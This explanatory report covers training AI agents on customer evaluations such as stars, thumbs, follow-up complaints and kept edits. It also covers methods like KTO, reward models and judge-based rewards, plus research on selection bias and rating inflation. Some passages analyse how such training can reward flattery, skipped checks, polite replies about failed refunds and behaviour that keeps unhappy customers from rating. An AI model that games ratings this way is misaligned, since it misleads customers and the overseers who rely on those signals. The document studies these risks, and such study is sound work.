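# Customer evaluations as a training signal for AI agents

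## How a customer's evaluation becomes reward

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps for someone else, using tools such as a search engine, a payment system or a code editor. Companies now use agents for support requests, software, bookings and paperwork. A customer evaluation is any judgment of the agent's work by the person who asked for it. It can be a score, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up, a comment, such as thanks or a complaint, or an action, such as correcting the result without comment. Developers keep these evaluations and train later versions of the agent on them.

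A shop might use an AI support agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, checks the returns rules, calls the payment system and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The customer gives five stars. The shop's software stores the request, each tool call, each message and the rating. That night or weeks later, a training program reads the record, turns the five stars into a number or a label, and adjusts the agent to make the same sequence of actions more likely the next time a customer reports a cracked kettle.

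The stars apply to the agent's whole sequence of actions, so if it skipped a check and still got a high rating, training makes skipping the check more likely along with everything else it did. The customer also rated the agent's message without knowing whether the money had arrived, which they will learn only days later. Looking this up in the payment system would give a verified outcome, a check of the work that does not depend on anyone's opinion. The stars are a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the shop wants. A five-star rating for a refund that never went through is a false approval.

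The agent contains a language model, a network whose adjustable numbers (its weights) determine how probable each next piece of text is. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The refund agent's weights amount to its policy. Reward is the number that training adjusts the model to increase. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) describe reinforcement learning in *Position* as learning from interaction. The agent acts and receives a reward, and a learning rule shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A reward model is a second model that learns to predict the evaluation a person would give, so that a computer can score work no person has seen.

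### What customers leave behind

Customer evaluations come in several forms, which differ a good deal in how much effort they require from the customer and how much information they give the developer.

- **Thumbs and emoji reactions** cost one tap. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they built predictors for "love" reactions, thumbs up and thumbs down.
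- **Stars** add degrees, though customers may disagree about what three stars means.
- **Surveys** arrive after the case closes and ask about satisfaction or whether the problem went away. The answers may concern the company as much as the agent.
- **Written reactions** range from "thanks, looks good" to a paragraph of complaint.
- **Follow-up requests** are evaluations that nobody asked for. A customer who repeats the question in other words probably did not get an answer.
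- **Continuing or leaving** is cheaper still to record. Meta's predictors included one for whether the user carries on the conversation within ten minutes.
- **Edits kept or undone** show what the customer could live with. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, collected the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud left standing after an agent had made its suggestion.

Follow-up messages are the richest of these in ordinary chat. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from two public collections and marked every user turn after the first for feedback. In WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for daily tasks, 30 of 34 second turns contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 turns from the fifth onward. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. Users rephrased the request, pointed out an error with or without correcting it, or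 asked for something missing.

A finer rating scale does not make an evaluation more useful. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) found that real five-star ratings of translations on the shopping site eBay were too unreliable to yield significant improvement. The site also collected signals from people's cross-language searches, and these did improve the translations. People searching were trying to find something, and their behaviour reflected whether the translation helped.

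### Customers and annotators

Language models have learned from human judgments for years, mostly those of annotators, whom developers pay to rate or compare outputs. In Meta's project, an annotator saw the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more candidate replies. The annotator answered fixed questions, such as whether a reply was a needless refusal or a stock phrase, and often ranked two replies to the same message. Nie and colleagues made these rankings the main source of reward because they could control the composition of the annotation data, whereas the signals from real users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

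Unlike an annotator, a customer has a stake in the result, which Dong and colleagues consider the great strength of customer data. Programmers are responsible for the code they ship, so they fix an agent's bad suggestions, and their fixes supply knowledge the agent did not have. But a stake also gives people reasons to approve of the wrong thing. For example, a customer who receives a refund that the shop's rules forbid has good reason to give the agent five stars.

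The customer also sees less than an annotator might. A developer can show an annotator the full log of tool calls, while the customer sees only the chat window. In one of the test environments that Kongsilp (2026) used in *Learning through Discernment*, the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database that the agent is supposed to change. Customers also usually see only one attempt, so they can judge whether they liked it but have nothing to compare it with.

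Annotators rate whatever the developer assigns, whereas customers rate when they feel like it. Before the rating comes, the agent also has the customer's complaint and tone, and perhaps their order history and earlier conversations, so it can fit its work to the person who will judge it. Some developers want this. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on users' long-term conversation histories so that it suits each of them better. The same information would let a policy learn which customers respond to an apology.

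### Fine-tuning on approved attempts

The plainest way to use an evaluation is as a sieve. The developer collects a batch of episodes, throws out those below some threshold, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. For each piece of text in an approved episode, the training program nudges the weights so that this piece becomes more probable given what came before it. In symbols, training lowers

$$-\sum_{(x,y)\ \text{approved}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

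where *x* is the request, *y* the agent's work and π_θ the policy with weights θ. The rating itself does not occur in the formula. A four-star and a five-star episode count the same once both pass, and a one-star episode teaches nothing at all.

The method comes from fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A model generates many attempts, trains on the correct ones, and repeats the process. Kongsilp kept this loop but, in some of the experiments, replaced the checker with a model that reads the user's reaction, fine-tuning a small agent every night on the day's approved attempts. The quality of the training set then depends on how accurate the customers' approval is, because the agent learns to imitate any wrongly approved attempt that gets through the filter.

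Meta's variant replaces the customer's evaluation with a predicted one. For each message from real traffic, a model writes several candidate replies, a reward model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if its score exceeds a threshold. Nie and colleagues tried predictors for all their user signals and kept two, "continue" and "thumb up", for choosing training examples this way.

Edits can do more than filter training examples, because the customer has written the right answer. The Echo system treats the code just before and just after the cursor as two fixed anchors and waits while the programmer works between them. When the programmer moves to another file or changes an anchor, the system takes the code now between the anchors as the target. A second language model trims that code to the length of a single suggestion, and the agent learns to produce it from the original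 context. With this method, Dong and colleagues raised the share of suggestions that programmers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%. That is a large gain in a live product, but acceptance is itself a customer evaluation, so the result shows that programmers liked the suggestions more and doesn't measure how well the accepted code ran.

### Learning from single good or bad labels

Filtering out the work that customers rated badly discards the information in their complaints. The best-known alternative needs pairs of answers to the same request, with a note of which one a person preferred. Customers rarely supply such pairs because the agent does each task, such as processing a refund, only once. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only a good or bad label on each piece of work. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who argued that people judge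 outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

The method keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model π_ref, and defines an implied reward for each piece of work:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the model in training is twice as likely as the frozen copy to handle the kettle refund in this way, the implied reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it is half as likely, the reward is about −0.69. These numbers measure how far training has moved the model towards or away from handling the refund this way, and no person assigns them.

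Training then compares the implied reward with a reference point *z*₀, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from its frozen copy in general. The value of an example is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label is bad.} \end{cases}$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between 0 and 1, β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λ's set how much good and bad examples weigh. Training lowers the average of λ − *v*, using the λ for each example's label. This raises the probability of approved work and lowers that of rejected work, relative to the general drift. A change that makes everything more probable also raises *z*₀, so it does not lower the average.

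For star ratings, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest counting scores above a cut-off as good and those below it as bad, with extreme scores weighing more. If bad labels outnumber good ones ten to one, they recommend giving each good label ten to fifteen times the weight of a bad one. In one test, they discarded up to 90% of the good examples, and the model still outperformed one trained on pairs with DPO, the standard method for pairs. Across models from 1 to 30 billion weights, KTO did as well as DPO or better. However, most of these tests used single labels made by splitting pairs from research datasets, not labels from an agent's customers. They show that the format is sufficient, but they don't measure how good real customers' labels are.

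The flat ends of the S-curve can limit the harm from mistaken ratings. If the other examples have already made a piece of work far less probable than it was in the frozen copy, a good label on that work may well be a mistake, but it barely changes the weights. This protection is absent when training starts, because the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every implied reward is zero and every example lies on the steepest part of the curve. At that point, a false approval of a polite message about a refund that failed affects the weights as much as an honest approval would.

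### Predicting approval, then reinforcement

Both methods so far learn only from work that some customer evaluated. A reward model lifts that limit. Its developer takes past conversations with a record of whether the user pressed thumbs up and trains a classifier to predict the press. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the classifier's output, then σ(*u*) is its estimate of the chance of a thumbs-up, and training lowers

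$$-\big[s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big],$$

with *s* = 1 where the user pressed and *s* = 0 where the user did not. A missing press therefore counts as evidence against the reply, even if the user simply put the phone away.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes several replies to one message, the reward model scores each, and the training program raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the others. It repeats this many times with fresh replies. To keep the model from wandering into strange text that happens to score well, the objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model:

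$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average predicted approval. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are.

The reward then depends on what the classifier has learned. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that the Meta assistant team's predictor of "love" reactions favoured warm farewells and was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. The team behind Meta's characters ultimately did not use predicted thumbs ratings as a direct reward. Nie and colleagues call the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question, and used theirs only to pick training examples.

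Even a reward model built mainly on annotators' rankings can mislead. The twelfth version of Meta's characters beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on messages from real users, according to the reward model's scores. It won only 43.7% on a separate set of internal conversations. When Meta released it to a random share of users, the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce replies that the reward model could no longer score reliably, and from then on they treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

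### A judge that reads the next message

Most customers don't press a feedback button, but many send another message. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) uses that next message as the source of reward. Its system is built around OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. While the agent keeps working, a second language model acts as judge. It reads what the agent did and the user's reply or tool output that followed, then extracts two signals.

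The evaluative signal is a judge's vote of +1, −1 or 0 on the customer's reaction. The judge is instructed to vote +1 if the customer moves on or says thanks, and −1 if the customer asks for a redo, corrects the result, restates the request or asks for any other change. Unclear reactions get 0. The system can ask the judge several times and take the majority vote, and the result becomes the reward for that step.

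The directive signal captures the advice in a user's message. If the user writes, "you should have checked the file first", a vote of −1 records the displeasure but loses the advice. The judge therefore also checks whether the message contains a usable correction and, if so, writes a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original request and has the same model recalculate the probability of each piece of its earlier reply and of the likely alternatives. Some words become more probable and others less, and training moves the model towards these probabilities even without the hint, so that next time it behaves as if it had already received the advice. Because hints can be vague or irrelevant, the system writes several, keeps the one whose effect stays closest to the model's own likely wording, and caps the size of each adjustment. The final training objective adds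 the two signals together.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated users, with a larger language model playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher working on school mathematics. They counted the sessions until the agent's first reply met the user's wishes three times in a row. When all three users trained one shared model, the agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions with the combined signals, 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone. When each user had a separate model, the combined method needed 15.0 sessions, almost the same as the 15.1 needed by each of two rival systems that only stored notes about the user.

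The users' preferences limit what these numbers show. The student disliked bold text and numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens (roughly, word pieces), and the teacher wanted phrases like "well done!". An agent can satisfy all three and still get the mathematics wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn a customer's taste from conversation alone, within a dozen or so sessions, but it is hardly evidence that the policy learns to do the work better. When the customer misses an error, a judge instructed to score thanks as success has no way to detect it either.

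### How much the evaluations hold

Developers use customer evaluations, despite their problems, partly because the alternatives are limited. They can train agents on mathematics and code with automatic checks, or on tasks they invent, but they cannot invent everything that customers will ask for. Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed agent meets situations its training never covered, that goals and surroundings change after release, and that the agent's own actions affect what happens next. They see little reason to ignore evaluations that keep arriving. The volume can be enormous, as with Cursor's code-completion system, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Their other commercial example is the ride service Lyft, which let its matching system learn from live results and gained over $30 million a year in revenue. Lyft's system learned from what happened after each match, though,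 which is closer to a verified outcome than to a star rating.

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, make a similar complaint about waste and add that real interactions seldom return a number. In their method, the model writes down lessons from its past attempts, and training then builds those lessons into its weights without using a reward. This worked on two simple puzzle games, where the feedback shows clearly whether a move succeeded, but a customer's reply is seldom that clear.

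The stronger argument for training on customer evaluations is that customers know things a model can't work out with any amount of extra computing. A customer knows that the kettle was a gift, that the old bank card has expired, or that the report is for a board that hates charts. If evaluations carry such facts, they teach what no other training data can. Jin and colleagues report that training on organic feedback improved performance on reasoning and other tasks, using a fixed set of conversations rather than a live loop. Two other studies examined this more directly and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

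In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend measured whether a complaint helps a model repair its own answer. They took 500 hard questions with good answers and created 2,000 flawed answers by planting four kinds of error, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting the condition that keeps a database command from erasing everything. A model then tried to improve each flawed answer, once with a line of simulated feedback and once without. Google's Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% without feedback and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from under half to about four fifths. Even feedback that said only that something was wrong raised Gemini's rate to 89.7%.

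Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The large model resolved 70% of the issues without seeing the complaint and 89% with it, while the small model resolved 26% and 53%. They then took the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two answers was better. On the real complaints, it chose the repaired answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. It often preferred an answer that had better style but still contained the error. Judges did worst on the kind of question that models could not repair without feedback, and the researchers take this as a sign that the feedback contained information missing from the models' weights.

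The result is solid for the planted errors, because the right repair was known. It is weaker for the real complaints, which counted as resolved if a model judged that the new answer did what the user had asked. That model's verdicts agreed only slightly with a human reader's (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance; on the planted errors it was 0.81). If a user's complaint was wrong and the answering model complied, that would also count as a success. No model was trained in this work; the models used the feedback immediately but did not retain it.

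In a July 2025 study, Liu and colleagues gathered negative feedback from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly try out and compare chatbots. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to the original requests, either with access to the complaint or from scratch. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on these answers, using 20,000 conversations for each setting. For comparison, they also trained on answers to randomly chosen requests, and used KTO to train on the good and bad labels alone.

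On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, the complaints helped in most cases. One of the models, Vicuna, rose from 6.09 to 6.86 after training on complaint-informed answers from WildChat, but only to 6.38 after training on answers written from scratch to the same requests. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, complaint-informed answers lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while answers to random requests raised it to 28.7. KTO on labels alone barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the data. The other model, Mistral, improved after KTO in all four comparisons, though one gain was only from −19.0 to −18.8 on WildBench, and it still scored well below the versions trained on rewritten answers.

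The positive labels looked even worse, because requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. Liu and colleagues read some of them and found users praising the chatbot for complying when it should have refused.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think faulty judging explains the earlier disappointing results, and they are probably right about part of them. Liu's team had also used a reward model to compare the new answers head to head. On LMSYS, the complaint-informed answers won only 19% of the time when the reward model was not given the complaint. A reward model that scores style highly would produce this result. Faulty judging explains the WildBench scores less well, because the questions there are new and come with no complaint for a judge to overlook.

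A simpler explanation is that the two teams measured different things. A complaint can identify exactly what one answer lacks and still be a poor guide to answering the next customer. Consistent with this, when a model in the later study sorted the real complaints by whether they would apply to everyone who asked the same question, it kept only 47.9%. The rest were matters of personal taste, such as a complaint from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentioned being vegan. On present evidence, specific complaints are valuable for fixing the job at hand, but their value as general lessons is much less certain, and that of bare approval is lower still. Both studies also used chat, where users can read the whole answer, whereas an agent's customers often cannot inspect its work.

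### Borrowing from research on job appraisal

Organisations tied pay and promotion to ratings by supervisors, colleagues and clients long before anyone trained AI models on customer ratings. Psychologists and economists have spent decades studying what such ratings measure and what people do to raise them. The findings about raters should apply fairly directly to AI agents, because the customer is still a person who sees only part of the work and whose rating can depend on mood, memory and politeness. Errors that arise in the rater can occur whether a human or an AI is being rated.

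The analogy is more doubtful on the worker's side. Employees who flatter a manager want something, such as a raise or a quieter life, and they weigh it against their pride and the risk of being caught. A model has no career to protect, and training strengthens whatever behaviour came before good ratings, so it can learn to flatter without a motive if flattery was rated well. Theories that explain workers' behaviour by ambition, fairness or fatigue may predict a model's behaviour correctly for the wrong reason, or fail altogether.

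An employee might receive one formal appraisal a year, which a single grumpy supervisor can decide, while a model may learn from millions of ratings. Suppose each rating is the sum of the work's merit, an error that all customers share, and an error specific to one customer on one day. Averaging a million ratings shrinks the specific error a thousandfold but leaves the shared error unchanged. A method that compares replies with one another cancels the shared error if it is the same for every kind of work. But if the error is larger for some behaviour, such as a confident tone, training will reinforce that behaviour. A bias too small to matter in one person's appraisal can therefore matter a great deal in training, and the resulting change in behaviour reaches every customer at once because they all deal with the same policy.

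Much workplace rating takes place between people who will keep working together, so a rater may want to return a favour or avoid a grudge. Customers have less reason to do either, because a support agent seldom meets the same rater twice. Personal assistants are the exception. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, simulated users returned to the same agent session after session, and its weights changed to suit them. For agents of that kind, studies of long-standing pairs of supervisor and subordinate may be a better guide than studies of one-off service ratings.

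## Why most ratings are missing and the rest are too kind

Most customers never rate the agent that served them, though the share who do depends heavily on the setting. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007 and found that about 70% of buyers and sellers had rated their trading partner. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rate, they put the figure at about 41%. Users rate AI products far less often. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the quality of a language-model product from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, assumes that about 7% of satisfied users leave one. Meta's "love" reactions had a rate of only 0.1%.

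A developer can make up for a low response rate by waiting for more ratings only if chance decides who responds, which was not the case on eBay. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that the median seller had 100% positive ratings and the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. They suspected that unhappy buyers mostly kept quiet, so they divided each seller's positive ratings by all of that seller's sales, rated or not. A seller with 60 positive ratings and no negative ones from 100 sales then scores 60% instead of 100%. This measure predicted whether buyers would come back to eBay, and buyers who saw search results that favoured high-scoring sellers were more likely to buy again.

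Other work on eBay also suggests that dissatisfied buyers often leave no rating. Bolton and Ockenfels ran an experiment on the live site and found that sellers who unfairly split the gains from a trade received fewer ratings than sellers who split them fairly. Dellarocas and Wood estimated, with some assumptions about why people stay silent, that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of sales. Yet in the American data that Bolton and colleagues collected, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn.

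With AI products, the imbalance seems to run the other way. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* starts by assuming that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to press a button as satisfied ones. This figure isn't a measurement, but conversation logs make it plausible. *WildFeedback* (2024) used rubrics that GPT-4 had derived from thumbs ratings to search 148,715 longer conversations from WildChat, and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of them and satisfaction in 5,447. Only about 12.8% of the conversations contained either, whereas Liu and colleagues, who manually read a small sample from the same source, had found feedback in nearly half of the turns. The amount of feedback found evidently depends on what counts as feedback.

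### Training on the customers who answer

Suppose the refund agent satisfies 90% of customers when it works carefully and 60% when it works hastily. If 70% of satisfied customers respond but only 20% of dissatisfied ones, roughly the eBay pattern, careful work gets 97% positive ratings and hasty work gets 84%, so the real gap of 30 points shrinks to 13. Under the 2026 assumptions, 7% of satisfied customers and 17.5% of dissatisfied ones respond. Careful work then gets 78% positive ratings and hasty work gets 38%, and the gap grows to about 41 points. Both sets of ratings misstate how good the agent is, but they still rank careful work higher.

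The hasty way can overtake the careful way in ratings when the agent's behaviour affects who responds. Suppose the hasty way closes the chat so abruptly that only 1% of its dissatisfied customers find the rating button, while its satisfied customers still respond at 7%. Its ratings are then 91% positive, against 78% for the careful way, and a developer who trains on them will reinforce haste even though every customer who responded rated honestly.

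Meta's thumbs-up predictor counted silence as disapproval, which creates a different problem. If 90% of users are satisfied and 7% of those press the button, 89% of the replies without a press still satisfied the user. The predictor can still learn something useful, because it estimates the chance that a user is satisfied multiplied by the chance that a satisfied user presses the button. But an increase in either chance raises a reply's score. People may be more likely to press buttons when they say goodbye, which would help to explain why Meta's other predictor, for "love" reactions, came to favour warm farewells.

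### Weighting by the chance of a response

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for missing answers. They give each answer a weight equal to one divided by the probability that such a person would answer. If business customers rate one refund in five and private customers one in twenty, a business customer's rating counts five times and a private customer's twenty times. The estimated average rating over all *N* customers is

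$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\ \text{responded}} \frac{R_i}{\pi_i},$$

where *R*ᵢ is customer *i*'s rating and πᵢ the probability that this customer responds. The customer appears in the sum with probability πᵢ and then contributes *R*ᵢ/πᵢ, so the expected contribution is exactly *R*ᵢ, as if everyone had answered. The same weights can go on the training examples.

The correction works only if every kind of customer has some chance of responding, because weighting can't make up for a group with no ratings. A harder condition to meet is that, among customers who look alike in the developer's records, the decision to respond must not depend on the rating they would have given. The eBay evidence suggests that this condition did not hold there. An annoyed buyer may stay silent while a satisfied one with the same history, seller and purchase leaves a rating. Weights calculated from the records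 treat the two alike, so they don't remove the bias.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* drops that requirement and lets the chance of a response depend on satisfaction itself. Let *s* be the share of users who are satisfied, *a* the chance that a satisfied user presses thumbs up, and κ*a* the chance that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs down. A share *sa* of all interactions then gets a thumbs-up, and a share (1 − *s*)κ*a* gets a thumbs-down. In the paper's worked example, an operator's dashboard shows 5% thumbs-up and 10% thumbs-down. The operator assumes that about half of users are satisfied and obtains *a* = 10% and κ = 2.

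The same dashboard counts fit other explanations equally well. If 80% of users are satisfied, then *a* is 6.25% and κ is 8. Two counts cannot determine three unknowns, so the result depends largely on the assumed satisfaction rate, which is what the operator wanted to learn. The method reduces this dependence by treating its values as the centres of wide ranges, but only outside evidence, such as a check on a random sample of cases users didn't rate, could decide between the two explanations.

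The paper also assumes that customers' habits in pressing the rating buttons depend on the interface, and so stay the same across versions of the model as long as the interface does. This assumption is sensible enough for monitoring a product, but much riskier for training on the ratings. Training reinforces any behaviour that makes pleased customers more likely to press a button or displeased customers less likely to, so the habits change with the model.

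### Reluctance to pass on bad news

The ratings that customers do give tend to be lenient, meaning higher than the work merits. Research on human raters has found several causes of leniency, not all of which apply to software.

One reason is that people generally dislike telling others unpleasant things. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their experiment, participants had either good or bad news for another person, Glen, and were more willing to pass on the good news. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the design was meant to rule out other explanations, such as how the recipient had treated the messenger before or what reward or punishment the messenger could expect. However, Vaswani (2014) reports that all but one of the participants gave Glen the message once he prompted them.

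Later experiments disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. For *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 330 women took part in pairs, and researchers timed how long one woman in each pair took to respond when she had good or bad news for a close friend or a stranger. The reluctance appeared with both friends and strangers, and the data fitted better with the explanation that messengers were protecting the impression they made. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 participants communicated with the recipient face to face, by text message or by email. Participants were again most reluctant to give bad news, equally in all three channels, but these results fitted better with a private fear of distressing the recipient.

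The two explanations lead to different predictions for AI agents. Fear of causing distress should fade if customers believe software has no feelings to hurt. Concern about looking unpleasant should depend on whether customers expect a person to read the rating. The finding about channels suggests that typing a judgment instead of speaking it doesn't make people candid. But all the recipients in these experiments were human, so the experiments don't directly test how people rate AI agents.

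### Ratings that decide pay and promotion

Managers have further reasons to be lenient, and some admit it. Longenecker, Sims and Gioia interviewed 60 executives about how they appraised their staff for *Behind the Mask* (1987). The executives described deliberately raising scores to reward people they liked, encourage loyalty or further their own plans, and sometimes lowering them to punish a rebellious subordinate who worked well. These interviews show that the practice exists but don't measure its effect. According to HKUST's (2010) summary of research by Wang, Wong and Kwong, the same rater may also inflate one person's score and deflate another's, depending on how well each performs and what the rater hopes to achieve, so subtracting a fixed amount from each rater's scores would not correct for this.

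More experiments have measured how scores change when they have consequences. Jawahar and Williams (1997), in *Where All the Children Are Above Average*, pooled 22 studies with 57,775 participants. Each study compared ratings used for administrative purposes, such as a pay rise or promotion, with ratings used for research or staff development. The administrative ratings were 0.25 standard deviations higher, or 0.32 after a correction for the unreliability of such ratings. Three studies supplied 92% of the participants, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight. Weighting by size would have raised the uncorrected figure to 0.40.

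The average hides a wide spread. Allowing for differences between settings, they put the range of true effects between −0.46 and 1.11, so in some places administrative ratings may well be harsher. Part of the spread follows a pattern:

| Setting | Extra leniency when the rating has consequences (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Real organisations | 0.41 |
| Laboratories | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 0.50 |
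| Student raters | 0.22 |
| Superiors rating subordinates | 0.40 |
| Subordinates rating superiors | 0.09 |

Some of these figures come from few studies (only six for laboratories), and the settings overlap because students often rate in laboratories. Still, the effect is largest where the rater knows the person, will meet them again and can harm them with a low rating. Usually none of this is true of a customer who taps thumbs down on a refund agent. But if the company uses the rating to decide the bonus of the employee who supervises the agent, and customers know it, they have the same reason as a manager to be lenient, because a low rating could reduce someone's pay.

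### Fear of retaliation and blind feedback

Until 2007, eBay's buyers and sellers rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared immediately. Buyers pay first, so they have more reason to complain, but a buyer who complained first gave the seller a chance to retaliate. Bolton and colleagues found evidence of retaliation in the timing of ratings. In more than 85% of the sales where both sides left problematic ratings, the seller had rated second. Sellers who gave a negative rating after receiving one did so within a median of 0.77 days, compared with 2.98 days when the buyer's rating had been positive. The two sides' ratings also agreed much more closely when the seller rated second (a rank correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). Shared annoyance over a bad deal would not by itself make the order matter so much.

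With blind feedback, the site shows neither rating until both parties have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed, so neither can respond to the other's rating in their own. RentACoder, a marketplace for programming jobs, made this change in May 2005, and Bolton and colleagues compared its ratings before and after. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. But average scores barely moved, and programmers received fewer ratings than before.

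A marketplace does not record how good the work was, so the same team built a laboratory market where they could observe the quality. They had 192 students trade for 60 rounds in groups of one seller and three bidders. The winning bidder paid, the seller then chose a quality from 0% to 100%, and each could rate the other at a small cost. Some sessions used eBay's open system and others the blind one. A third version kept the open system but also let buyers give a detailed rating that the seller never saw individually.

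Under blind feedback, buyers were about 8 percentage points more likely to give a neutral or negative rating for the same price and quality, mainly when quality was between 40% and 99%. Buyers praised perfect goods and condemned terrible ones under either system, and fear made them more lenient only about goods in between. But blind feedback also lowered the share of buyers who left a rating, from about 80% to 68%, because they could no longer earn a good rating by giving one first.

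The one-sided detailed rating did better. About 77% of buyers still rated, their detailed scores were as tough as blind ones, and the market realised 27% more of the possible gains from trade than under the open system. The blind system's 16% improvement was not statistically significant. eBay adopted the detailed ratings in 2007, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers with poorer ratings before the 2008 change tended to get better ones afterwards. Buyers no longer had to fear a negative rating in return, which alone would have lowered sellers' ratings, so some of those sellers probably began to behave better, although unusually bad records also tend to improve by chance.

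Customer evaluations of AI agents are already one-sided, since the agent does not rate the customer. But customers may still have a weaker fear of retaliation when they judge the work during the conversation. For example, someone who still needs the agent to release a refund has some reason to stay polite until the money arrives.

### Scores that rise for years

Retaliation does not seem to be the main cause of leniency, because ratings can be lenient even when feedback is blind. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour platform where employers and freelancers saw each other's ratings only after both had submitted them or after 14 days. The share of jobs with a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85%, and the average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Ratings also rose on four other marketplaces in the paper's data,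 including one for holiday homes and a competing labour platform.

Ratings might have risen because freelancers improved, so Filippas and colleagues looked for measures of satisfaction less prone to inflation, including the text of reviews. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016, the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, while the rating predicted from the text rose only to 4.25. By this measure, 67.7% of the increase was inflation, and the true share was higher if employers' language had also grown kinder. Jobs that employers called "terrible" got an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

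The platform also added a private question for its own use, asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who privately answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars, but almost no employers gave a favorable private answer and a low public rating.

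Filippas and colleagues explain the pattern with a small model. After bad work, an employer gains *b* from telling the truth, such as a sense of honesty. A bad rating costs the freelancer Δ*w* in future pay, and the employer feels some fraction *c* of that loss, through guilt or through trouble with the freelancer. The employer gives a false good rating when

$$b \le c\,\Delta w.$$

A private rating doesn't affect the freelancer's pay, so Δ*w* is zero and employers answer honestly. When ratings are public, some employers lie. As more of them do, a good rating becomes less informative to the next employer, the pay gap between good and bad ratings narrows, and employers have less reason to lie. The model therefore predicts that scores climb quickly at first and then level off, as they did on the platform.

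In March 2015, the platform made a change that was close to an experiment on *c*. It began to publish the private scores, but only as averages updated after every five new ratings, so freelancers could not tell who had given which score. The private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. Fear of retaliation would not explain the rise, because retaliation was still almost impossible. Employers seem not to have wanted to harm the freelancers' prospects, even anonymously. This is the most convincing evidence in the field that kindness alone can inflate ratings, because the platform changed the consequences of the score and left its anonymity nearly intact.

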